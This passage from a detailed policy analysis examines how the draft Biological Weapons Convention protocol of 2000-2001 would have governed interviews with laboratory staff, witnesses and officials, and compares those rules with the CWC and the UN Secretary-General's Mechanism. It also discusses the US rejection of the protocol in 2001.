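The wording in the first row matters because a right obliges the state to make interviews possible, whereas "may" could be read as allowing the team to ask and the state to decline. In February 2000, the paragraph introducing all the team's on-site activities, including interviews, also had a bracketed phrase requiring "the appropriate consent" of the receiving state. If delegations had kept those words, a government could have refused every interview without breaking the protocol.

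The word "relevant" narrows the group of people who can be interviewed, and the clause does not settle who decides which staff are relevant. The state has the first say, because it must tell the team which relevant staff are available when it briefs them on arrival. But the briefing also helps investigators. In the American scenario for a challenge inspection, the authorities told almost the whole workforce to stay at home. Under the draft protocol, officials would have had to explain at the outset who was absent, and a misleading answer would have been on record from the first day.

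Whom inspectors can interview could also depend on how the protocol defines "facility". One working definition covers laboratories, buildings or parts of buildings, with the word "rooms" still in brackets. On a university campus, the people who look after the test animals may work in a different building from the microbiologists. A government could then argue that the animal keepers were not personnel of the investigated facility, although they might know which infections the animals had.

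### A secret as a reason not to answer

The largest loss for investigators under the draft protocol is the state's duty to supply information. The CWC limits inspectors to requesting information the inspection needs, and requires the state to provide it from another source if an operator stays silent. The draft keeps the limit but drops the requirement. If a scientist stayed silent, investigators would have to rely on what they could find elsewhere and on the state's general obligation to show that it complies.

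The draft also gives the state two more grounds for objecting. In a facility investigation at a vaccine plant, for example, an investigator might ask a fermentation scientist which strain she grew in March and how much of it. Under paragraph 46, the official beside her could object only that the question was irrelevant, which would be hard to argue. Under the draft, he could admit that it was relevant and still object because strains and yields are commercial secrets. A question need only "impinge on" such data, a test that is easy to meet in an industry where the production method is often worth as much as the product.

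The team leader may resubmit the question in writing with an explanation of why it is relevant, but this does not address the objection of an official who has already conceded its relevance and objects to the disclosure. The clause gives her no procedure for arguing that the answer justifies the disclosure or for offering to accept a less revealing answer. It also sets no deadline for the reply.

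If secrecy blocked a question, an inspector under the draft protocol could not easily turn to documents instead, as an inspector under the CWC often can. The draft allows the state to protect records under the same access rules, so a state that could withhold information in an interview could usually withhold the records containing it. Delegations had also bracketed the whole paragraph on examining records and, within it, a phrase that would have made such an examination a last resort.

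Some delegations saw that states could abuse the right to protect commercial and security information. A proposal of August 2000 for the protocol's general provisions would have confirmed that right but barred states from using it to hide breaches of their obligations. It was still in brackets, meaning it had not been agreed. Even if it had been, nobody at the site could have enforced it, because showing that a state was hiding a breach would normally require the information it was withholding. The rule would mainly have helped governments argue afterwards, in the protocol's executive council, that an objection had been improper.

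There is still a reasonable case for allowing wider objections. Under the CWC, an official who wants to protect an unrelated secret has to claim that the question is irrelevant, which may be untrue and looks evasive. The draft biological weapons protocol would have let an honest official give his real reason. Investigators could then have tried to settle the point another way, perhaps by asking for a yes-or-no answer or looking at the fermenter. However, a dishonest official could have given the same reason.

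### Whose consent, and who hears it

If negotiators had adopted the bracketed consent requirement, an employee could have declined an interview without giving a reason. The CWC has no consent requirement, but this one fits VEREX's view that staff should not be forced into trial-like interviews.

The draft's consent rule, however, does not specify who asks the employee. If officials relay the request and report a refusal, the investigators cannot know whether she refused or was even asked. Because consent must be explicit, they cannot treat her silence as agreement either. UNMOVIC had a similar problem in Iraq in 2003, when most of the people it invited to private interviews declined, although it at least had the right to exclude officials.

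Paragraph 46 lets inspectors record "any refusal", which in context seems to mean a refusal by the state. The draft protocol makes this explicit by adding "by the receiving State Party". A government that told an employee to decline an interview would therefore not have formally refused. The team could still describe the episode elsewhere in its report, but the clause would not expressly authorize this, and the government could point to the employee's right to decline.

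The draft could have closed much of the gap by requiring the team to ask the employee directly, in front of officials if necessary, and record her answer. The team could also have recorded how many people it asked and how many agreed, because forty identical refusals would be far more significant than one. The same draft is stricter about medical data a few paragraphs later. It requires "informed written consent" before investigators may see medical records that identify a person, and it obliges a state that refuses medical data to explain its refusal in writing. Neither requirement applies to interviews.

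The draft protocol would have required both the employee's consent and the presence of the state's representatives at an interview. An employee willing to talk only without officials could therefore refuse, but could not ask for a private interview. The draft names a legal adviser and a senior member of the facility's staff as people the state may bring.

For the company, this is an improvement on paragraph 46, which does not mention managers, but the employee may not welcome her boss's presence. The lawyer would also attend as one of the state's representatives. He might well protect her, but the clause would not oblige him to act for her. She could ask for her own lawyer only if national law gave her that right.

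### Notice, the plan and the clock

Paragraph 36 of the February draft requires the team to give advance notice of interview requests but doesn't say how much. Ten minutes would satisfy it, and so might a day if the state insisted. Officials would know earlier, because after the briefing the team must prepare a plan listing the areas, documents and personnel it wants to see, and give the state a copy before the investigation starts. The team must also give the state any revisions. Investigators who learned on the second day that a technician had run a freeze-dryer at night would have to give notice before interviewing him about it.

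The state can comment on the plan, but these paragraphs give it no right to remove a name. It may tell the team that certain areas, buildings or documents are sensitive, and the team must take this into account. That list does not include people, so the state could not declare a scientist off limits as it could a room.

The team would have had 84 hours, as in a challenge inspection under the CWC, but the February text did not settle when that period began. Under one bracketed option it began at the briefing, so the briefing and the planning would have used up to five hours before the first interview if both ran to their proposed limits. The team could have split into more than two groups only if the state agreed. The experts at Tucker's workshop on challenge inspections wanted two groups to interview in parallel while others took samples, which would have required the state's permission under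 the draft.

Investigators would have reached the staff much sooner than inspectors can in a challenge inspection, where up to 108 hours may pass between landing and access. The August 2000 proposals required the state to bring the team to the edge of the site within 24 hours of arrival. With three hours for the briefing and two for the plan, interviews could begin about 29 hours after landing, plus a period for settling the final perimeter, whose length the negotiators had left blank. Including the minimum 12 hours' notice, the state would have had about 41 hours, plus that period, to prepare its employees. That is enough time to rehearse a few people, but it would be harder than in a challenge inspection to remove equipment and invent an explanation for the empty space.

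As under the CWC, a scientist who preferred to be elsewhere could still have driven away unsearched.

### Why an interview would have mattered more

Under the draft protocol, the team could take samples only after concluding, from what it had already learned, that sampling might provide significant information needed for its mandate. This limit makes sense because a swab from a vaccine plant can reveal a valuable strain, and it may pick up traces of a dangerous organism that occurs naturally or that the plant handles legitimately.

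Interviews would therefore have helped determine whether the investigators could sample at all. A technician who mentioned that her section had once worked with anthrax might give them the reason they needed. An official who cut her off would keep her answer from the team and also weaken the case for sampling. Losing an answer matters less in a chemical inspection, where sampling does not depend on this kind of preliminary finding.

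Access to information about staff health would depend on consent. If the workers at a supposed yoghurt factory had all received an anthrax vaccine, investigators would want to know why. To see the workers' medical files, they would need each worker's written consent, and the state could still refuse access or make the data anonymous. Asking the workers about their vaccinations would be quicker, if they agreed to talk and nobody objected.

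### The proposals of August 2000

The consent rule no longer had brackets by the end of the Ad Hoc Group's twentieth session, held in Geneva from 10 July to 4 August 2000. The new version appears in the BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (2000), dated 16 August, in an annex of proposals for "further consideration" by the chairman and the Friends of the Chair, the diplomats who led the work on particular subjects. Unbracketed wording in this annex meant that someone had recommended a solution, but delegations had not necessarily accepted it.

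The rest of the interview clause is the same as in February, but several rules around it changed. The proposals kept the disputed requirement for the employee's consent but dropped the bracketed phrase that would have made every activity depend on the state's consent. Activities still had to follow the protocol's access rules, as in February. The 84 hours would now start when the team got access to the site, so the briefing would no longer reduce the time for interviews. Investigators could examine records, including electronic data, whenever their mandate required it, and the words about a last resort were removed.

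In return, the team would have needed the state's permission to take samples and its consent to see medical records. Under the February draft, the state could have refused a sample only if it made every reasonable effort to show that the sample had nothing to do with the suspicion. Overall, the August changes would have made interviews and documents easier to obtain and physical evidence harder.

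This was probably a bad trade for investigators. VEREX had warned that staff might lie, and investigators in Syria could check what people told them because they had blood tests and soil samples. An investigator who could question scientists but needed their government's permission to take a swab would often be checking the scientists' answers against documents from the same government, and the two would agree if the government had prepared both.

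The argument over investigations continued in February 2001, when South Africa and the United States both submitted papers on the subject, according to a list of documents kept by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

### What survived into the composite text

Tóth's composite text of 30 March 2001 had to settle every passage still in brackets. *The Composite Protocol Text* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001), the most detailed contemporary assessment, compares Tóth's draft with the latest rolling text article by article. It finds that the annex on investigations largely follows the rolling text, with compromises where brackets remained, but it does not discuss the interview clause. Judging by the earlier drafts, Tóth probably kept both the clause and the consent rule, since only the words on consent were in dispute in February 2000 and the August proposals favoured keeping them.

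The evaluation is clearer about the access rules that would have governed every interview. The state would have had to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance and to enable the team to fulfil its mandate. The team and the state would have negotiated the nature and extent of access, with the state making the final decision if they disagreed. An official could therefore have prevented an interview even if the employee consented. The refusal would then clearly have been the state's, and the team could have recorded it that way.

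Pearson and colleagues consider this a reasonable balance. They supported the protocol and describe most of the chairman's compromises similarly, so their approval is weak evidence that investigators would have learned much from staff. Their argument for the protocol relies less on any single method. They compare checking compliance to a jigsaw, in which nobody needs every piece as long as the available ones clearly come from the same picture. A cheating state would have to keep its declarations, records, websites and staff's statements consistent with one another, which becomes harder as more information becomes public.

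The argument works well when the pieces of information come from independent sources. It applies less to an interview in which officials have seen the investigators' plan, sit in the room and can stop an answer, because the interviewee is then likely to repeat the state's declaration. Such an interview could still expose a careless government, since people contradict documents by accident, but it would pose little risk to a government that had prepared properly.

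Under the CWC, the requesting state's observer has no duty to protect the secrets he hears. Tóth's composite text would have required both the observer and the government that sent him to protect any confidential information he acquired, which would have given hosts one less excuse to confine him to a separate room.

A facility investigation under the composite text would also have been harder to start than a CWC challenge inspection. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless a three-quarters majority votes to stop it, whereas a facility investigation would have needed approval from a simple majority of those present and voting, or 26 votes if all 51 members of the planned council voted. Pearson and colleagues expected investigations to be extremely rare because they are so political. If they were right, very few scientists would ever have been interviewed under the carefully drafted rules.

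### Talking to staff during visits

International staff would have had most of their contact with laboratory workers during visits. Visits had strong support from the beginning, but governments disagreed about their purpose. At the 1994 conference Germany, speaking for the European Union, proposed "information visits" to declared facilities. Brazil wanted visits that would help governments prepare and check their declarations, with routine inspections only for the most sensitive sites. A later bracketed draft on voluntary visits from the BWC Ad Hoc Group left open whether a state would request, volunteer for or invite a visit. The possible purposes in the draft ranged from help with paperwork to resolving a specific concern.

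Visitors who come to help with a form will ask different questions from those who come to resolve a suspicion, and staff will treat them differently. The composite text therefore created separate kinds of visit, with a combined limit of 120 a year worldwide.

Randomly selected transparency visits would have made up half to three-quarters of all visits. They were meant to increase confidence that declarations matched what facilities were doing and to keep the secretariat's knowledge of declared work up to date. Visitors would have had enough access to fulfil their mandate, but the visited state would have decided the nature and extent of all access inside the facility and to the information there. In their account of these visits, Pearson and colleagues mention no right to interview anyone. Because the host controlled access, it could have responded to a request to speak to a laboratory assistant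 by offering the director instead.

Few laboratories would have been visited often. Each state with declared facilities would receive at least two random visits in five years and at most seven in one year, and no single facility could receive more than three in five years. Several European governments expected to declare tens of facilities each. A country with 40 could therefore receive between two and 35 random visits in five years. With only two, at least 38 of its laboratories would go unvisited. Over a decade or so, visitors might learn enough about a country's laboratories to notice unusual activity at one of them, but they would learn little about any particular scientist.

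Voluntary assistance visits would probably have produced the most open conversations, because the state would have requested them and the visitors would have been there to advise. Random visits could also run for up to two extra days if the state wanted advice or technical cooperation. The experts at Tucker's workshop suspected that people say more in informal settings than in formal interviews, and a biosafety adviser who spends two days in a laboratory hears a good deal about how it works. But if such conversations were used as evidence, they would soon have ended, because a government whose request for help led to an accusation would not ask again.

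Clarification visits came closest to an investigation, because they began with a specific doubt about a declaration. The parties would first exchange letters and then meet, and someone would suggest a visit only if the doubt remained. If the state did not offer one, the Director-General would report to the executive council, which could decide to send a team anyway. For example, a laboratory might have declared a small production line while its published papers described a much larger one. An interview with the engineer who runs the line could probably resolve the discrepancy quickly, and a government whose declaration was truthful would have good reason to allow it.

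The clarification procedure was weakest for laboratories that a state had not declared. If another state raised the matter, the accused government could choose between this procedure and ordinary consultations. The Director-General, acting alone, could only ask the government to submit a declaration. To question the staff of a secret laboratory, the organisation would in most cases have needed the scientists' consent and a facility investigation, which required a majority vote.

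## Interviews of witnesses, patients and officials in the draft biological weapons protocol

A field investigation under the draft protocol would have given investigators another way to reach people who knew something about a weapons programme. A team would have gone to a place where people, animals or crops had fallen ill, or where a state believed someone had used a biological weapon. People there could have asked to speak to the team without officials present, a choice the draft never offered to laboratory staff.

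Field investigations were to be much larger than facility investigations. Under the BWC Ad Hoc Group's proposals of August 2000, the area could cover 1,500 square kilometres for human disease, a little less than Greater London, and ten times that for disease in animals or plants. The team could stay for 30 days, compared with 84 hours at a facility. It would probably have needed this long because a biological attack may have begun days or weeks before anyone asks for an investigation. By then the germs may be gone from the soil, and patients' memories of where they had been may be the best clue to the source.

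Starting a field investigation would generally have been easier too. Pearson and colleagues set out the executive council votes that Tóth's composite text required.

| Reason for the request | Where it happened | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged use of a weapon | The requesting state's own territory | Goes ahead unless three-quarters vote to stop it |
| Alleged use of a weapon | Another state's territory | Goes ahead unless a simple majority votes to stop it |
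| Suspicious outbreak | The requesting state's own territory | Goes ahead unless two-thirds vote to stop it |
| Suspicious outbreak | Another state's territory | Needs approval by a simple majority |

The interview rules therefore had to work both for a government that believed an enemy had attacked it and wanted its citizens to talk, and for one that might have released the germs itself.

### Who could be interviewed

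The August proposals divide interviewees into three groups. The first is eyewitnesses and anyone else who could provide information about an incident. The second is people who may have been exposed or, if the victims are animals or plants, whoever is responsible for them. The third is "other individuals", such as national and local officials and the staff of medical, veterinary, pharmaceutical and agricultural institutions.

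The first group is broad enough to include most of the other two. It would also cover an officer who ordered an attack, whom Part XI of the CWC's annex does not clearly cover. Interviews with exposed people have the narrower purpose of establishing how the exposure affected them, so a patient who had also seen a low-flying aircraft would count as an eyewitness when the team asked her about it.

Interviewees in every group must give explicit consent. A medical examination or blood sample requires informed written consent from the patient, family or legal representatives. A patient could therefore describe her illness but refuse to give blood. Part XI requires neither kind of consent.

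The limits on questions differ slightly between groups of interviewees. With patients, officials and institutional staff, the team "shall seek only" information that is relevant and necessary to its mandate. With eyewitnesses it "may seek" such information, without the word "only". The difference is probably due to untidy drafting, since a general rule elsewhere in the annex forbids the team from seeking information clearly unrelated to its mandate.

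### The right to speak alone

Interviews with all three groups take place in the presence of the state's representatives "unless the individual concerned indicates otherwise". The representatives are also supposed to assist, "if possible and appropriate". For example, a local official might explain to a foreign doctor which well a farmer was talking about.

The choice of privacy was still in dispute in the rolling text that the BWC Ad Hoc Group issued in February 2000.

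| Rule | February 2000 | August 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit consent to the interview | No brackets | Unchanged |
| Interviewee may exclude officials | In brackets for all three groups | Brackets removed |
| Interviewee may object to questions | No brackets | Unchanged |
| Interviews with people who have left the area | Whole paragraph in brackets | Only a phrase about residence in brackets |

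If delegations had struck out the bracketed words, witnesses would have been in the same position as laboratory staff. Neither text shows which governments wanted this, and the August version was still a proposal.

The drafts do not explain why a witness should have this choice and a laboratory technician should not. The obvious reason is commercial secrecy, since a technician could reveal a fermentation process and a farmer whose sheep have died could not, but this does not explain why the third group would have had the same choice as the farmer. That group includes pharmaceutical staff and government officials, who also know many secrets.

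Oddly, this could have given the same person different rights in two interviews about the same outbreak. Suppose an outbreak began near a vaccine plant and a field team asked to interview one of the plant's microbiologists. She could make the officials leave the room. According to Brugger's *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text*, the composite text allowed a field investigation to lead to a facility investigation if a facility was "directly relevant" to the concern. If the council approved one at her plant, officials could attend her second interview even if she objected and the questions were identical.

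Secrecy can therefore be only part of the reason. Negotiators probably had patients and farmers in mind when they wrote the field rules, and their own companies when they wrote the facility rules. Patients also expect some privacy when they describe symptoms to a doctor, and the team's medical members would have found it hard to work without it. A government that called in investigators after an attack on its own territory would have had little reason to insist on listening in.

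The distinction is defensible for most interviewees, since a witness describes what happened to her, while an employee may be describing her employer's property. It is weakest for people who are both witnesses and employees, like the microbiologist. Governments seem either to have overlooked this overlap or not to have objected to it.

### What officials would learn anyway

Officials attend the interview unless the interviewee objects, but the draft does not specify when she must object or whom she must tell. If the officials are already in the room, she may have to ask them to leave. If the team asks her beforehand whether she objects, it still has to explain to the officials why they cannot come in.

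The August proposals require the team, "where relevant", to give the state advance notice of the timing of interviews with specific individuals, and the state may propose other times. The government would therefore have something close to a list of interviewees' names, and its officials would know which interviews they had not attended. If forty people in a village let the official stay and two asked him to leave, the government could easily identify those two.

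The rules on records protect the witness less. On request, the team must give the state copies of all the information it recorded during the investigation, and these paragraphs make no exception for private interviews. The February text requires the "most stringent protection measures" for medical information, including samples, but not for the rest of what a witness says. Read literally, the draft would have let an official whom a witness had excluded from her interview request the notes afterwards. The team might have left out names, but someone who knew the village could often have worked out who was speaking.

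The composite text seems to have kept this weakness. According to Brugger, the investigated state could receive copies of all information gathered during an investigation.

A government that did not want private interviews could also tell people to let the official stay, without making them refuse to talk. The team would know only that the witness had not asked for privacy. A low number of private interviews under the protocol might therefore have meant that people were afraid, or that they did not mind the official. Inspectors in Iraq in 2003 at least knew how many people had refused a private interview.

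The right would still have been useful. Many witnesses fear a mayor, an employer or a neighbour more than the national government, and a mayor might never see the interview notes. A private interview also lets investigators ask follow-up questions before anyone can coach the witness. The drafters could have protected witnesses better by making interviews private by default and letting a witness ask for an official to be present. She could then have had privacy without revealing that she wanted it. Neither the February nor the August text includes such a rule, and a state confident of its innocence might have taken it as an accusation.

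### Objections and interpreters

Both the interviewee and the state may object to a question, whereas under the CWC and the draft's facility clause only the state may. Either can object that a question is irrelevant or would harm national security or commercial secrets. These grounds suit a government much better than a villager, who cannot formally object that an answer would incriminate her or endanger a relative. In practice she could refuse to answer, because the team has no power to compel her.

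When someone objects to a question, the team leader may put it to the state in writing, as in a facility investigation, even if the objection came from the witness. This could hurt the witness. For example, a woman alone with the team might decline to say which officer told her family to leave the village the day before people fell ill. A written question would reveal to the government what the team suspected and possibly who had prompted the suspicion. The leader does not have to send it, and a sensible one would look for the answer elsewhere.

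In practice, a private interview also removes the state's right to object to questions, because its officials do not hear them. Governments that valued this right had a reason to want the privacy wording in brackets, although the texts do not show that this was their motive.

Under the draft protocol, interpretation is provided by the investigation team "or, where requested, by the receiving State Party". Under the CWC's general rules, the state provides or arranges it. The draft is better for the witness if the request has to come from the team, which seems the natural reading. If the state could insist on its own interpreter, a government employee might remain in the room after the officials had left. The team could argue that the interpreter was a representative of the state and had to leave with them, but the draft does not define "representative" for this purpose.

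### People who have left the area

People who qualify for an interview may be outside the investigation area. During an outbreak, hospitals transfer patients, families flee, and armies post soldiers elsewhere. The area also cannot cross an international border, so it can exclude a town a few kilometres away. Under paragraph 29 of the August proposals, the team may name these people to the state, which "shall enable" the interviews.

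Under paragraph 29 of the draft protocol, a government that had moved a doctor to the other end of the country would have had to make her available for interview. She would have kept all her other rights, including consent and the choice of privacy. The CWC's general clause contains no similar requirement.

The February version was disputed and also weaker. One bracketed phrase would have required the state only to make "every reasonable effort", and another would have made the duty apply "as a rule". The August version drops both phrases, along with the words "as soon as possible", so the duty would have been firmer but less urgent. In a 30-day investigation, a government could have complied in the last week, too late for the team to check much of what the doctor told it.

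In August, one phrase remained in brackets, limiting the paragraph to people "normally resident in the investigation area". It would have covered a family that had fled, and the transferred doctor if she lived there, but not a lorry driver who passed through on the day of the release or an official from the capital who visited a local laboratory the week before. Visitors might be more valuable witnesses than residents. If ten people from different towns fell ill after stopping at the same market, investigators could use their movements to identify the place and day of the release more precisely than they could from the movements of residents who went there every morning.

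The team must also give the state the medical or epidemiological information that makes the interview necessary. This is easy for patients but awkward for the visiting official, who matters to the investigation for reasons unrelated to his health. The government also learns from this information how the investigation is going.

Paragraph 29 requires only the state under investigation to enable interviews. The Director-General would have notified other states if the team might need to enter their territory, but the team would have needed the neighbouring government's cooperation to question refugees across the border.

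### What the composite text probably kept

Tóth's composite text kept the framework for field investigations. Brugger lists at least 12 hours' notice, a team of up to 30 people, access to the area within 48 hours of arrival and the 30-day limit, but does not mention interviews. Most of the interview rules probably survived, since Tóth took most of the text on investigations from the rolling text.

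The choice of a private interview is less certain than the rest, because delegations had disputed it and, according to UNODA's list, the United States submitted a paper on the field rules as late as February 2001. Tóth could have kept the wording or dropped it as part of a compromise. Even if he kept it, the state had the final decision on access. The August proposals apply the access rules to all on-site activities, including interviews, so a government might have claimed that it could also decide how interviews took place. The better view is that access concerns places and that the specific right to speak alone would prevail, but a team leader might not have persuaded officials at a hospital of this.

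### The UN Secretary-General's Mechanism

Because the protocol never became law, an investigation of an alleged biological attack today would more likely use the UN Secretary-General's Mechanism, which was used for the 2013 mission to Syria. The mechanism covers chemical, biological and toxin weapons, and a member state can start the process by reporting a possible use to the Secretary-General. UNODA's *Updated Appendices to the UNSGM Guidelines & Procedures* contains the mechanism's working rules, including a page of guidance on interviews.

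The guidance mostly covers interview technique. Experts adapt standard medical and epidemiological questionnaires to the case before they leave. One team member leads the interview and another records the comments. Interviewers should ask clear questions, avoid leading the witness, and follow up anything unexpected. They also ask the witness to draw a map of the incident and, if possible, any munition she saw. If she draws the munition before seeing any photographs, the drawing can later help investigators judge whether she saw the fragment that a government produces.

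The guidance has equivalents for hardly any of the draft protocol's rules. It does not require the interviewee's consent, does not specify whether officials may attend, and gives nobody a right to object to a question. UNODA's *Interviewing of witnesses/victims* states that planners "should consider the involvement and consent" of the government receiving the mission. This does not give the government a veto, since planners can consider consent without obtaining it. But a mission has to enter the country, as the UN found when it negotiated with Syria in 2013, and a government that can refuse entry can also bargain over interviews.

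States that joined the protocol would have accepted its interview rules years before any investigation. Under the Mechanism, the UN and the government have to agree on the rules during a crisis, when evidence is deteriorating and the government has the stronger position. The Mechanism's open wording does allow a cooperative government to grant a mission's request for private interviews without breaking any rule. But if a government insists on attending, the mission has no text to cite against it.

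The Mechanism protects confidentiality somewhat better than the draft protocol. The team records every interview and tells interviewees that it will handle the data confidentially, and its experts must undertake to keep all information about the investigation confidential. The appendices contain no equivalent of the draft protocol's duty to give the state copies of everything on request. However, the model report includes an annex for "records of interviews conducted" and does not instruct the team to remove names. The 2013 mission chose to identify survivors by number, but a future team would have to decide this for itself.

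The state can still influence what a mission hears. It may control access to sensitive information and areas and mark information it gives the team as confidential. The mission plans for its own interpretation needs, but a government reporting an attack on its own territory also tells the UN whether it can provide interpreters and other support.

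## The rejection of the biological weapons protocol in 2001 and the talks since

The interview clauses were among the less disputed parts of the draft protocol, and delegations argued mostly about other things in the last months of the negotiations. The clauses were lost when the United States rejected the whole protocol in July 2001.

### Two drafts in the spring of 2001

When the Ad Hoc Group met in Geneva on 23 April 2001 for its second-to-last session, delegations had two texts to consider. The rolling text was 343 pages long. It contained more than 1,200 pairs of brackets, according to *Compliance and verification* (2023), a briefing from the BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP), which reports on BWC meetings. Feakes's count is slightly lower. Tóth's composite text was about a third shorter. He told delegations that he had meant to make all of them unhappy, to show that the compromises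 were balanced.

Most delegations accepted Tóth's composite text as a basis for negotiation. In *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining*, a report on the session, Rissanen (2001) counts ten statements of support on the first day and some forty supportive countries by the end. China, Iran and Pakistan wanted to use the composite text only as reference material. On 4 May they joined Cuba, Indonesia, Libya and Sri Lanka in calling for an immediate return to the rolling text, although the group had fewer than 30 working days left. The session's final report called the rolling text "the underlying basis for negotiations", but in practice delegations had begun to work on Tóth's draft.

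Tóth picked out six subjects that needed more work.

| Subject | Main disagreement |
|---|---|
| Definitions | Whether defining a biological weapon would open loopholes or reinterpret the BWC |
| Declarations | How far back to declare old programmes, and how much biodefence work to declare |
| Visits | What random visits were for, and whether clarification visits could be compulsory |
| Transfers | Whether the protocol should replace national and Western export controls |
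| Investigations | How many votes it should take to start one, and how large an area it could cover |
| Entry into force | Which countries had to ratify first |

Tóth's list does not include interviews. On investigations, the European Union wanted a requested investigation to go ahead unless the executive council voted to stop it, and wanted teams to be able to take samples out of the country. There is no record of it complaining about the rules for questioning people. Tóth kept the list short because time was running out, so a missing subject could still be in dispute. But governments had three weeks to complain about the interview clauses, and the published account of the session mentions no complaint.

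Under the composite text, visitors could not have commented in their report on a host's refusal to give them access or information during a random visit. The rule would have indirectly affected conversations with staff, since visitors who asked to speak to a technician and met only the director would have had to leave that out of the report. Some governments objected to the rule, though their concern was access in general.

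The American delegation hardly spoke during the session. On the last day it thanked Tóth for his explanations and added that it interpreted some provisions differently. Iran had already warned that it would not make concessions only to "be surprised at the last stage".

### The American statement

On 25 July, the third day of the next session, Donald Mahley, the US special negotiator for chemical and biological arms control, announced that his government could not support the composite text, even with changes. In his speech, reprinted in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he argued first that the CWC was the wrong model. Only a limited number of plants make the chemicals needed for nerve agents, he said, and those plants need recognisable equipment because the chemicals are toxic and corrosive. States can therefore declare all of them, and an undeclared one is suspicious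 in itself. But almost any biological facility of some size could do weapons work. Mahley put the number of relevant American sites in the thousands, if not the tens of thousands, and said that it changed often.

Mahley argued that states would therefore declare an almost random selection of relevant facilities, and visitors would then see a random selection of those. Because visits would go where the biotechnology industry was, most would take place in countries unlikely to have a weapons programme. He concluded that such a scheme would not deter a government that wanted biological weapons.

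His second argument was that the draft put secrets at risk. The United States had the largest biodefence programme that any participant had described, so it had the most to lose from disclosure. He thought the draft's declaration rules protected this work too little, yet exempted enough sites for a cheating state to hide a large effort. Companies could lose secrets too, because a plant's total capacity can show competitors how large a market its owner expects, and the layout of its equipment can reveal why it is efficient.

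Mahley also argued that using the protections could cause harm. If a company shielded a room or withheld a figure, a hostile government or a competitor could accuse it of hiding something, and the company could clear itself only by giving up the secret. Interviews raise the same problem, since an official who stops a scientist from describing a yield may be protecting a trade secret, but the inspection team will still record that he stopped her.

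This argument fits badly with another passage in the speech. The United States wanted conditions in the protocol to satisfy its Constitution and its Senate, and Mahley admitted that other states could in theory abuse such conditions. He was not worried, because he thought any abuse "would be obvious to any objective observer". If observers can tell honest uses of a safeguard from dishonest ones, American companies should have less to fear from using it. Mahley could reply that malicious accusers are not objective, but they can already accuse a country that allows no visits.

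A clean inspection report could also falsely reassure governments, because a country with a secret programme could point to an uneventful visit as proof of its innocence. Mahley came close to raising this concern when he said that visits would have almost no chance of finding anything useful at a guilty site. But the danger he described in that passage was that visits would direct suspicion at innocent sites.

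### Whether interviews were a reason

Mahley did not mention interviews in his objections on declarations, visits and the protection of secrets. The closest he came was to say that American officials had considered "the most intrusive and extensive on-site activities physically possible" and concluded that even these would not produce useful, accurate or complete information. These activities presumably included unlimited questioning of staff. If so, the United States thought that no wording of the interview clause would help. Mahley did not give the analysis behind the officials' conclusion in his speech, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight they gave to what a scientist might reveal.

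Mahley's comments to reporters later that day suggest that he objected least to the part of the protocol that contained the interview clauses. Inspectors would have formally interviewed laboratory staff and witnesses in investigations, not in routine visits. Asked about inspections of suspected sites, Mahley said this was not an area where the United States had "great difficulty" (*Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). He thought such investigations might have some value if governments could direct them at places of particular suspicion, but that they could not be effective within this protocol. He did not explain why in that answer, but one possible reason is that a facility investigation would have needed a majority vote, a requirement the European Union also disliked.

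In his constitutional objection, Mahley said that parts of the composite text broke American requirements, but he declined to list them because delegates had heard them many times. A rule on questioning employees could have been one of those parts, since American officials had raised the Fifth Amendment when they analysed the CWC's interview clause. This is unlikely, though, because the August 2000 proposals required the employee's consent, which gives more protection than the Fifth Amendment. Access to private buildings would be a more likely target for a constitutional objection.

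On the available evidence, no state cited the interview clauses as a reason for rejecting the protocol. They were abandoned with the rest of the text, so the collapse is weak evidence of whether states would accept such rules. By February 2000 governments had nearly agreed on the wording for interviewing laboratory staff, and the United States, the protocol's most powerful opponent, gave no reason for disliking that wording.

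### Companies and their secrets

Reporters suspected that drug companies were behind the American decision. Mahley called this incorrect and said that all the US agencies had weighed the text's security benefits against its drawbacks. An official would probably say this whether or not companies had lobbied, so his denial is weak evidence. The speech does give biodefence its own section and treats company secrets mainly as one of the risks of visits. But the arguments about biodefence and company secrets support each other, and a government with a large biodefence programme did not need companies to persuade it that inspectors were a risk.

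Other governments cared much less about commercial secrets. Mahley quoted an unnamed delegation as saying that same week that confidential proprietary information concerned "only a few advanced countries" and that it expected the final text to drop all references to such information. Without those references, the interview clause would have let officials object to a question only on grounds of irrelevance or national security. This would have helped investigators but made it even harder for the United States and other countries with large drug industries to accept the protocol.

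### The defenders' replies

Almost every other government at the talks disagreed with the United States. Pearson, Dando and Sims note in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* that on 23 and 24 July more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states called for decisions based on the composite text, so that governments could adopt a protocol that year. Two more states spoke in favour on the morning of the American speech.

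Mahley asked whether inspectors would uncover illegal work, while supporters of the protocol asked whether declarations, visits and possible investigations would make a government planning such work less sure of hiding it. Pearson and colleagues' jigsaw comparison rests on the same reasoning. That reasoning is a good answer to the complaint that visits would sample only a few sites, because a cheating government would not know which sites or questions to prepare for.

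It answers the complaint about undeclared sites less well. A government could run its programme in an undeclared building that visitors would never enter, while everything it did declare was accurate. Mahley denied that the scheme would have any real deterrent effect, while supporters thought it would have some, and nobody had evidence from a working system to settle the question.

Supporters also argued that having no protocol would be worse. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, warned before the announcement that rejection would be "a stunning mistake" and would work against US security interests. The BWC's ban still bound its 143 members without a protocol, as Mahley replied to such criticism, but the ban alone gave nobody a right to inspect.

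### Would the protocol have survived without the United States?

BWPP disputes the now common belief that the protocol was nearly finished in 2001, pointing to the brackets in the rolling text and to the non-aligned countries that had rejected how Tóth put together his own draft. These countries' main demands had little to do with inspectors. China and Iran wanted to abolish the Australia Group, an arrangement through which mostly Western exporters coordinate controls on equipment and materials that could be used in weapons. They regarded it as a barrier to their economic development. Western governments refused to let an international body overrule a decision to deny an export. After informal talks in May, Tóth reported that the two sides were still "very far apart".

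The wide support in July may also have been less firm than it looked. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, some diplomats suspected that other delegations had endorsed the text to "score cheap points" because they expected the Americans to reject it.

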